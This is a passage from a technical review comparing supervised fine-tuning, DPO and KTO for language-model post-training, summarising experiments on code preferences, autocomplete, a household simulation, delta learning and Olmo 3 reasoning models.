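KTO behaves more like SFT here. With $z_0$ at 0 and β at 0.1, its loss on $y_1$ is 0.470 under the SFT solution and 0.510 under the DPO policy in the table. Raising the probability of $y_1$ lowers this loss, whatever happens to $y_2$. The loss cannot reach zero, because the probability of $y_1$ starts at 0.3 and can rise only to 1, which limits the log-ratio to 1.2.

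*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes an earlier version of the argument. It proves that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO. In its example, the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a policy that gives them 0.1, 0 and 0.9 can still minimise the DPO loss. The KL penalty in RLHF would rule that policy out, because the third answer is impossible under the reference model. Real language models give every answer a nonzero probability, so the version by Yin and colleagues is closer to practice.

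Small simulations show that DPO training can shift probability to answers outside the preference data. Xu and colleagues trained networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, and DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) used four prompts with four answers each. There, DPO mainly lowered the probability of the rejected answer, and on some prompts that probability went to answers outside the pair. Neither simulation used text, where answers share words and a training step on one answer changes the probabilities of many others.

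Yin and colleagues hypothesise from their example that SFT should be enough when the chosen answer is known to be as good as possible, as with code that passes every test, because moving probability elsewhere can only hurt. If better answers may exist that nobody has written down, as with efficient code, DPO after SFT could find them. This contradicts the usual rule of thumb, which is to use preference methods for checkable problems. But the argument covers only the prompts in the training set. A model that reproduces one correct solution with certainty may not have learned to solve other problems, and nothing in the DPO loss ensures that the unseen answers it shifts probability to are better than the chosen one.

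## The case for supervised fine-tuning alone

When a developer already has a correct answer to each prompt, the most direct approach is to train the model to produce it. The SFT loss falls only if the correct answer becomes more likely, which makes all other answers, taken together, less likely. A preference pair with the same correct answer carries less information, because it shows only that this answer is better than one particular wrong answer, and most prompts have countless wrong answers. The DPO loss can even fall while the correct answer becomes less likely, as in the earlier example with three answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to use SFT with gold-standard outputs and DPO with preference pairs but limited compute.

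Training with rejected answers also takes more work, time and memory. Someone has to find or generate them, and each training step has to process two answers instead of one. When Yin and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to write correct code, SFT took 122 minutes on average and DPO took 219. Running DPO after SFT took 344 minutes in all. Average memory use was 76 GB for SFT and 101 GB for DPO.

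Training on rejected answers can also be harmful or unhelpful. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes DPO failing on tool calls, in which a model fills in the parameters for running a program. The right and wrong calls often differed in a single parameter value, and when two answers are that similar, most of DPO's gradient cancels.

### Six code preferences

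Yin and colleagues hypothesised that DPO after SFT helps only where an answer better than the chosen one may exist. They tested this on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with test cases. They predicted that SFT would be enough for correctness, security and code smells (signs of poor structure that an analysis tool can detect), and that SFT followed by DPO would do better on efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

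The researchers built a separate set of 3,145 to 9,077 pairs for each preference. For efficiency, they chose the program that used the fewest processor instructions and rejected the one that used the most. For complexity, they compared the number of independent paths through the code, and for conciseness, they compared length. For security, they planted vulnerabilities in solutions and used the altered versions as the rejected answers. SFT used only the chosen programs.

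Six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters then wrote five solutions to each of 500 new problems. A problem counted as a success if at least one solution passed every test and also met the preference, for instance by being shorter than a baseline solution from APPS. Security had its own benchmark, which measures the share of secure outputs. These are the averages over the six models, in percent:

| Preference | Original model | SFT | DPO | SFT then DPO | Models on which adding DPO beat SFT alone |
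|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 0 of 6 |
| Security | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 | 3 of 6 |
| Code smells | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 0 of 6 |
| Efficiency | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 4 of 6 |
| Complexity | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 1 of 6 |
| Conciseness | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 4 of 6 |

When DPO replaced SFT, it performed worse on every model for every preference, including the three where Yin and colleagues expected it to help.

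The prediction for the first three preferences holds. Adding DPO lowered correctness on five models and left it unchanged on the sixth, and it lowered the score for smell-free code on all six. On security, each approach scored higher on three models, by less than one point.

The evidence for the prediction is much weaker on the other three measures. The prediction fails on complexity, where SFT alone led on five of the six models. On efficiency, adding DPO won on four models, but by only one or two problems out of 500 each time, and one of its two losses was by 13 problems. Adding DPO gave a fairly consistent gain only on conciseness, where its largest lead was still just six problems.

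Yin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that SFT followed by DPO is best for these three preferences. They rely partly on a different measure, the share of *passing* solutions that meet the preference. By that measure, adding DPO helped on all six models for conciseness, five for efficiency and three for complexity. They also compared one solution from each of a model's four versions on problems that all four had solved. The version trained with both stages had the best solution most often. So DPO made working code shorter and faster, but it also made some code stop working. A developer who can run tests and discard failures might accept that trade.

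### A hundred thousand near misses

A larger experiment, also on code, gives SFT more support. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained small autocomplete models, which fill gaps in source files. Such models tend to use methods, parameters, variables and imports that do not exist in the project. The researchers built 100,000 pairs, with real code as the chosen answers and plausible but wrong versions written by stronger models as the rejected ones.

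They compared SFT on the real lines with two methods that used the full pairs: DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a contrast term to the SFT loss. The test was Delulu, a benchmark of 1,950 gaps designed to provoke such inventions. The scores show how often the model's completion matched the real code exactly, in percent:

| Model size | Original model | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
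|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |

The ORPO result is more informative because ORPO trained on the same data as SFT, plus 100,000 rejected answers that targeted the errors in the benchmark. It gained a point or less over SFT, so the rejected answers added almost nothing when the correct line was available.

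DPO left both models far worse than before training. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to the models not learning where to stop, since they often kept writing past the end of the gap. That explains part of the damage on some of the other tests but very little on Delulu, where cutting the 7-billion-parameter model's completions to the right number of lines raised its score only from 24.2 to 25.8. A collapse this large suggests an unstable or badly tuned run, so it is better evidence that DPO is easy to get wrong than that it could never have worked on these pairs.

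### Corrections in a simulated household

The argument for SFT covers not only code, which a program can check, but also tasks where a teacher can supply the right next step. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) studied ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet within 30 actions, using typed commands such as "go to shelf 1".

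LEAP starts with SFT on demonstrations. The resulting model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then plays training games. When it fails, GPT-4o corrects the reasoning and action at the steps where the model went wrong. GPT-4o has access to every object's location, which the student model does not, but its instructions forbid revealing it. If a phone is on a desk, for example, GPT-4o might suggest searching the desks before the drawers because people usually leave phones on desks.

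A correction can serve as a demonstration for SFT, or as the chosen answer in a pair with the student's own action as the rejected one. Choudhury and Sodhi compared the options after one round of corrections. The two columns give the percentage of tasks completed in games similar to the training games (in-distribution) and in games that differed from them (out-of-distribution):

| Training on the corrections | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
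|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 65.7 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 74.3 | 71.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| KTO, with $\lambda_U$ = 0 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| SFT | 96.4 | 91.0 |

The KTO row is nearly a second result for imitation. Setting $\lambda_U$ to zero removes the gradient from the undesirable answers, so training does not directly lower the probability of the student's mistakes. KTO then updates only on the corrected actions, which is SFT with a variable weight. Choudhury and Sodhi chose this setting deliberately. They suspected that SFT did better than DPO because it treats the corrected action as better than every alternative, whereas DPO treats it as better only than the student's action. The KTO result fits that explanation.

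SFT had two other advantages in this comparison. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 60 times as high as that of DPO and KTO. LEAP's SFT stage also trains on all the data gathered so far, including the original demonstrations, while its DPO stage uses only the latest corrections. The table does not show how much of SFT's lead these differences explain. But DPO and KTO had the same learning rate, so it does not explain why the KTO run without bad examples beat DPO by 13 to 17 points. In the out-of-distribution games, SFT led that KTO run by only four games out of 134.

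### General chat data and 13 benchmarks

In the code and household experiments, the training data matched the test. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 at a student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, examines how general chat data affects a wide range of skills. It compares SFT with DPO, KTO, IPO and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds an SFT term to a DPO-like loss.

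All models came from the Mistral-7B family, and the preference methods had three starting points:

- a version of Mistral-7B that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 examples written by GPT-3.5
- the base model, with no SFT
- Mistral's own instruction-tuned model.

Preference training used UltraFeedback, a set of 63,000 pairs. The 13 benchmarks were seven reasoning tests plus GSM8K, MMLU, BoolQ, OpenBookQA (school science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (which scores conversations).

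| Test | SFT | SFT then DPO | SFT then KTO | DPO from base | KTO from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (average of seven) | 66.1 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K | 26.8 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 42.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 44.8 | 45.9 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.2 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| BoolQ | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| MMLU | 60.9 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |

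(The paper prints 65.64 as the reasoning average for SFT then DPO, but the seven scores in that row average 68.3.)

Of the four preference methods applied after SFT, KTO was the strongest, with the best reasoning average and the best scores on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA, BoolQ and MT-Bench. But outside mathematics, Saeidi and colleagues judged most of the methods roughly equal to SFT alone. The corrected reasoning average makes the gap a little wider than they thought, though most of that gap comes from one test of whether sentences about sport are plausible. Without that test, DPO's lead over SFT shrinks to 0.8 points and KTO's to 1.2. On the formal fallacies test, the closest of the seven to formal logic, SFT and all four preference methods scored between 51 and 53. Guessing whether each argument is valid would score about 50.

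Saeidi and colleagues make their strongest claim for SFT on MMLU. Applying any of the four methods to the SFT model lowered its score from 60.9 to between 59.1 and 59.9, and the researchers conclude that SFT remains superior for broad knowledge tests like this one. But when they applied the methods directly to the base model, without SFT, all four beat the SFT model, with DPO scoring 63.1 and the other three between 62.3 and 62.6. DPO and KTO from the base model also each outscored SFT on every other test in the table, and on six of the seven individual reasoning tests.

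Preference training may have taught the base model more than SFT did. Alternatively, SFT on GPT-3.5's conversations may have damaged what the base model already knew, while preference training changed the model less. The base model's scores would help decide between these explanations, but the study's tables do not include them. The training data also differed, so part of the gap may come from UltraFeedback having better answers than UltraChat. SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers would have separated the effect of the method from that of the data.

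The case for SFT is stronger on conversation than on multiple-choice tests. On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO applied directly to the base model scored lower than SFT, though KTO and CPO came close to it. A model can do well on multiple-choice tests by knowing the answers even if it is poor at conversation, so skipping SFT lowers scores less on those tests.

When training started from the instruction-tuned model, SFT on UltraChat scored close to the preference methods on most tests. On BoolQ, SFT scored 86.0, DPO 85.2 and KTO 86.2. Saeidi and colleagues recommend SFT in most such cases because preference data is hard to prepare. The big exception was TruthfulQA, where SFT scored 49.5 and DPO 68.2. Again, it is unclear whether DPO made the model more truthful or SFT undid some of Mistral's earlier training.

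### When both losses teach the same thing

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran a cleaner test of DPO as a replacement for SFT. They trained GPT-2, a very small model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. SFT trained on the correct label. DPO used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one, so both methods had the same information.

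SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone reached 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO reached 90.05%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Feng and Yang do not treat the differences as statistically significant. They attribute the near-tie to the task, which has only two labels, so preferring the right one is almost the same as predicting it.

The mathematics makes the point even more strongly. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. With two labels, the probability of the correct label is $\sigma(\Delta)$, and the difference between the labels' log-probabilities is $\Delta$. Feng and Yang's version of DPO has no reference model, so the two losses are

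$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

With their β of 0.2, the only difference is a scaling factor. Both losses fall whenever $\Delta$ rises, and under neither can probability shift to a third answer. The near-tie is therefore expected, and it is little evidence of how DPO performs on longer answers.

Their second task did involve longer answers. GPT-2 had to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines, with Shakespeare's own continuation as the chosen answer and one of the model's attempts as the rejected answer. The researchers scored each result by its overlap with the original text. The SFT model scored about 42, and adding DPO raised this by at most 0.28 points, which is about one standard deviation of the SFT model's score across random seeds. This is a weak test of DPO, though, because there were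 at most 131 poems for training.

### What demonstrations leave out

The main objection to relying on SFT is that imitation can only teach what someone can demonstrate. In many tasks, people can judge an outcome without knowing which action would have been right. For example, *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) describes a simulation of New York City populated by language-model agents. Its developers could label an agent's behaviour as desirable or undesirable from the outcome, but they had no correct next action to show it. They chose KTO because it fitted these labels, and they do not claim that it would beat SFT if demonstrations existed.

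Demonstrations also contain no mistakes, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well a model can learn to tell better code from worse. With SFT, a model also learns the incidental features of demonstrations along with the intended ones. Most completions in the autocomplete experiment were one line long, and after SFT the 3-billion-parameter model's score on gaps that needed several lines fell from 27.1 to 11.0. Adding contrast with ORPO did not solve this problem, as the score fell to 9.3.

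Adding information to the demonstrations can sometimes fix SFT's failures. *Discerning minds or generic tutors* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B as a tutor that responds differently to pupils who understand and pupils who are confused. SFT on the tutor's final replies alone made the model's teaching worse. KTO helped, but the model still asked both kinds of pupil much the same questions. The model adapted better with DPO, but SFT on replies that included the reasoning behind them worked best in most cases. The first SFT run failed at least partly because its demonstrations left out how a tutor decides what to say.

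A model trained by imitation can also become better than its teacher, as LEAP shows. GPT-4o completed 65.7% of the out-of-distribution games when it played without knowing where the objects were, and the student it had corrected reached 91.0% after one round. Llama 3 acted as its own teacher and improved from 65.7% to 91.8% in two rounds. In both cases the teacher had information during training that made the right action easier to find. Without such help, a developer whose best available answers are mediocre can only train the model to imitate mediocre answers, whereas preference training may still improve the model by using the difference between two mediocre answers.

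## The case for learning from pairs of better and worse answers

The main argument for DPO is that the difference between two answers can teach a model something that neither answer shows. Suppose two answers to the pens problem are both wrong: one correctly puts the pens into groups of three but miscounts the groups, and the other multiplies twelve by £2. SFT on the first answer would teach the miscount along with the grouping. DPO on this one pair would also teach both, but over thousands of pairs, the effects of slips that are equally common in chosen and rejected answers roughly cancel, so the training mainly favours grouping.

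In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) turn this into a testable claim. "Delta" means the gap in quality between two answers. The researchers propose that there are natural preference pairs whose chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes, but which can still improve it. SFT on those chosen answers does harm or at best nothing, while preference training on the pairs makes the model better than the chosen answers. They do not claim that every pair with a gap in quality will work.

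### Learning from weaker models

To test this, Geng and colleagues took the UltraFeedback pairs and removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The best remaining source was Vicuna-33B, a model from 2023. They then trained two Llama models, using either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs. These are the averages over eight benchmarks:

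| Model | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT did broad damage to the 8-billion-parameter model, lowering its overall score by 7.8 points. Its scores fell from 78.2 to 59.9 on IFEval, from 24.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval and from 43.0 to 34.6 on MATH. DPO clearly avoided this damage, but its overall gain of 0.6 points is less certain. The gain comes largely from IFEval and AlpacaEval, which are noisy, and the model got slightly worse at BIG-Bench Hard and coding.

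In another experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote the chosen answers itself, so they could not exceed its ability. The 3-billion-parameter Llama wrote the rejected ones. DPO on 50,000 of these pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the larger model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. When Geng and colleagues swapped the labels, so that DPO favoured the smaller model's answers, the average fell to 63.2. The 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is better evidence than the 0.4-point gain, because both runs used the same answers and algorithm.

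### From three headings to eighty-one

The clearest demonstration uses a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of headings, checked the counts with a program and trained the same model on the results. They then asked it for bolded sections in answers to new prompts, without giving a number:

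| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with two | 2.9 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

After SFT on answers with three headings, the model used fewer headings, closer to three. DPO with the same answers as the chosen ones made the model use far more headings than any answer in the data. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost none, so the direction of the difference caused the change.

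This extrapolation follows from the form of the DPO loss, which falls as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. A preference for three headings over two does not show that the model should stop at three. An answer with eighty headings can therefore gain probability even though nobody rated it, as the third answer did in the earlier example.

It is also a warning. In one sample answer, the count rose from 5 to 89 because the model had put almost every word in bold, and the text fell apart into fragments. By the chosen measure, the model had improved enormously. A developer who wants somewhat more structure, detail or caution can express the direction with preference pairs, but has to find the right amount by testing the model during training. (SFT on nine headings also overshot, so extrapolation is not unique to DPO, though DPO's was far larger.)

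### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

Geng and colleagues next tried the idea on Tülu 3, a full post-training recipe. Its original preference data came from a pool of strong models, and GPT-4o scored their answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, and no judge scored them. For their best pairs, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

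| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

(B stands for billions of parameters. The averages cover 11 benchmarks.)

Training on the best small-model pairs worked about as well as training on the original data. It scored 0.4 points higher, but that lead means little because the researchers kept the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu team had also done. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where it scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

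A small model that is weaker than Tülu on average can still be stronger on a particular benchmark. On MATH, the largest of the three gains from small models' pairs took Tülu from 31.2 to 42.6, but the Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers scored 63.1. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 41.6, so the MATH results do not show a student learning from a weaker teacher. GSM8K gives better evidence, because pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 66.2, raised Tülu from 76.0 to 79.8.

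To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers must be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made Tülu worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that when even the rejected answers are much better than the student's, DPO trains the student away from good behaviour.

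Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning. They first tried a stronger judge and a newer pool of models, but the resulting pairs worked worse than the old OLMo 2 data. They suspected this was because nearly all the answers were now good. They fixed the problem by including weak models in every comparison and rejecting the worst answer.

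### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers can work in logistic regression, a far simpler setting than a language model. A model here is a vector $\theta$ that sorts points $x$ into two classes, giving label 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta, x\rangle)$, where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The true label is 1 whenever $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$, for some unknown vector $\theta^*$. The points follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, so a model's error rate is its angle to $\theta^*$ divided by π.

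Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of the student's angle to $\theta^*$, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for two teachers, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. Both teachers label every point. The better teacher's label $y_c$ is the chosen one, even where it is wrong, and the other teacher's label $y_r$ is the rejected one. The loss is a stripped-down preference loss with no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(y_c - y_r)\,x$$

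The gradient is zero wherever the teachers agree. Averaged over all points, each step moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive however bad both teachers are, so their difference always contains some push in the right direction. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm when it reinforces the student's own. A short enough run of training improves the student if

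$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle > 0$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular to each other, so the second term is usually tiny. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs work once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The full theorem extends this from exact averages to training on random batches.

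The guaranteed improvement may be small. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2% according to the formulas. Training much longer would eventually turn the student towards $v$, where its accuracy would be about 57%, below both teachers. The classifier has the same weakness as the model that wrote eighty-one headings, because its loss determines which direction to move in but not how far to go.

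The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors are random with respect to the student's. Language models learn from much the same web text and often from one another's outputs, so they probably share many errors. The result explains how two weak teachers can help a stronger student, but we can't use it to predict whether a given pair of language models will.

### When the difference is mostly style

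Two models differ in more than quality. If the larger one uses more bulleted lists, every pair from those two models teaches a preference for lists along with any preference for correct answers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how informative such a habit is. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller model's, someone who sees only that feature can pick out the chosen answer with probability

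$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose one model writes all the chosen answers and uses lists in 80% of them, while another writes all the rejected answers and uses lists in 30%. Picking the answer with a list, and guessing at random when both or neither has one, then identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this figure. When the answers come from many models and a judge chooses between them, lists appear in the chosen answer in some pairs and in the rejected answer in others, so they are a weaker clue to which answer was chosen.

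Their experiments conflict with the Tülu result. They took the preference dataset for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and regenerated the answers with one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised the OLMo model's average on four tests by 4.8 points. The regenerated data, averaged over several choices of the two models, lowered it by 0.1 points. Six other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also did better with the original data.

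The single-pair data contained the shortcuts that the formula describes. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the judged data. For another pairing, formatting marks alone perfectly separated the two models' answers to GSM8K questions. During training, the models learned to rank single-pair data more accurately than judged data, without a matching gain on the benchmarks.

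Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, still with no judge, instead of removing the style differences directly. This raised the average gain for three of the four models they trained, including Gemma2-2B, where it rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four still gained much less than with judged data, so variety among the generators explains only part of the gap.

It is unclear why Geng and colleagues matched the results of judged data and Curci and colleagues did not. Length may be one reason, since the chosen answers in Geng's best dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones. But Curci's team also had pairs with almost no length difference, and those did poorly too. The two studies also differed in their student models, generators and amount of tuning. On present evidence, a single pair of models is a cheap source of preference data, but developers need to check that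 data and can't rely on it to replace judged data.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B, on pairs of solutions written by a smaller Nemotron. They tried every combination of right and wrong final answers for the preferred and rejected solutions. All four raised the model's mathematics average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring right answers over wrong ones worked best, but even the reverse helped. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the training signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. That is possible, but solutions with wrong answers should usually contain worse reasoning too. Some of the gain may therefore come from DPO training regardless of the labels, which a run with randomly assigned labels would have tested.

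### Olmo 3's reasoning models

Olmo 3 applied delta learning to models that write long reasoning traces before they answer. Few open models wrote such traces at the time, so Ettinger and colleagues could not assemble a varied pool for a judge to compare. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took the chosen trace from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. They filtered the chosen traces for unsuitable topics and mentions of the model's identity, but did not filter the rejected ones, since their errors might make the contrast more useful.

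The team then compared DPO on the pairs with further SFT on the chosen traces, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model:

| Test | Before | More SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
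| BIG-Bench Hard | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores, including the three not shown. DPO raised seven and lowered three, including IFEval, which it lowered slightly more than SFT did. The gains on AIME, LiveCodeBench and ZebraLogic are many times the usual variation between runs, which is strong evidence that the rejected traces taught this model something it could not learn from the chosen ones alone.

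The released 7-billion-parameter Think model shows a similar mixture of gains and losses. DPO raised its AIME 2024 score from 69.6 to 74.6 and LiveCodeBench from 67.8 to 75.1, but lowered MATH from 94.4 to 92.4 and IFEval from 77.9 to 75.9. The loss on MATH is also well beyond normal variation, which counts against any simple claim that DPO improves mathematics. In the 32-billion-parameter model, MATH rose slightly, from 95.6 to 95.9, but IFEval fell again.

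DPO also gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from the 7-billion-parameter model before and after DPO and averaged the same ten tests:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from one run. After RLVR, the model that had gone through DPO led on eight of the ten tests and trailed by at most half a point on the other two. RLVR also reversed the drop in instruction following, raising the IFEval score from 75.9 to 82.3. But on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, the model scored slightly lower than it had before RLVR.

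The team compared the models using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. With up to 32 attempts, the DPO model solved more AIME problems than the SFT model. This suggests that DPO made the model able to solve new problems, rather than only making it more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally.

### Were the demonstrations simply too weak?

SFT may lose these comparisons only because its demonstrations are worse than what the model already writes. Geng's experiments with weak data were designed this way. The results show that DPO can use data that is useless for SFT, but not that DPO beats SFT when good demonstrations exist. SFT did far better in the autocomplete and household experiments, which had good demonstrations.

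Olmo 3 may not answer the objection. Qwen3 32B is much stronger than the student, averaging 83.2 on the ten tests against 70.3, but Ettinger and colleagues suggest that its traces were still weaker than the data the student had already learned from. That earlier data included code that had passed tests and answers that a program had checked against the instructions, whereas the chosen traces had no such check. The experiment therefore compares DPO with more SFT at a point where the student had little left to gain from imitation.

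Geng and colleagues also tried SFT on stronger demonstrations. Tülu-3-8B-SFT improved only when the Qwen model that wrote them was stronger than Tülu, and stronger Qwen models produced larger gains. Even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved Tülu less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter one. The setup favoured DPO in two ways, however. Tülu had already gone through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, which left less for further SFT to add, as the researchers acknowledge. For each source of chosen answers, they also tried several sources of rejected answers and reported DPO's best result, while SFT had a single dataset per source.

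Lee and colleagues came closest to a fair test. They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics with traces from either a weak or a strong source. In the weak pairs, the chosen trace came from s1-7B and the rejected one from s1-3B, with no check on the answers. On AIME 2024, s1-7B scores only 18.5, against 61.0 for Nemotron-8B. In the strong pairs, both traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and the correct one was chosen over the incorrect one. SFT on the weak chosen traces made the model worse and SFT on the strong ones made it better, while DPO gave similar gains with either set. So the objection is right about SFT, whose effect depended on the quality of the demonstrations, but DPO worked without good ones.

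A decisive test would start from a model that had not already learned from similar demonstrations, and use correct answers from a source that outperforms it on every benchmark. One copy of the model would be trained with SFT on those answers, a second with DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones, and a third with SFT followed by DPO, with equal effort spent on tuning each. A fourth copy would be trained with DPO on the same pairs, but with the "better" and "worse" labels assigned at random, to separate the effect of the difference in quality from the effect of preference training in general.

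## The case for learning from single good or bad labels

Users of an assistant normally see one answer to each prompt, so they can mark it good or bad but can't compare it with another. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for this kind of feedback. They expected a model to learn less from a single label than from a comparison, and hoped that developers could make up the difference by collecting more labels, which are cheap.

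The KTO paper reports that KTO did as well as DPO or better in its experiments without any extra data, and therefore argues that the shape of a loss matters as much as the form of the data. It groups DPO, PPO and KTO as "human-aware losses" because all three value an answer relative to a reference point. It also argues that no loss, including KTO, is best everywhere, and that developers should choose one to suit their data instead of relying on a default.

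### From 1 to 30 billion parameters

The first experiments used four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. All seven trained on the same mixture of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answers were better than the SFT target answers for the same prompts. People wrote many of the target answers, so a win rate of 50% was hard to reach.

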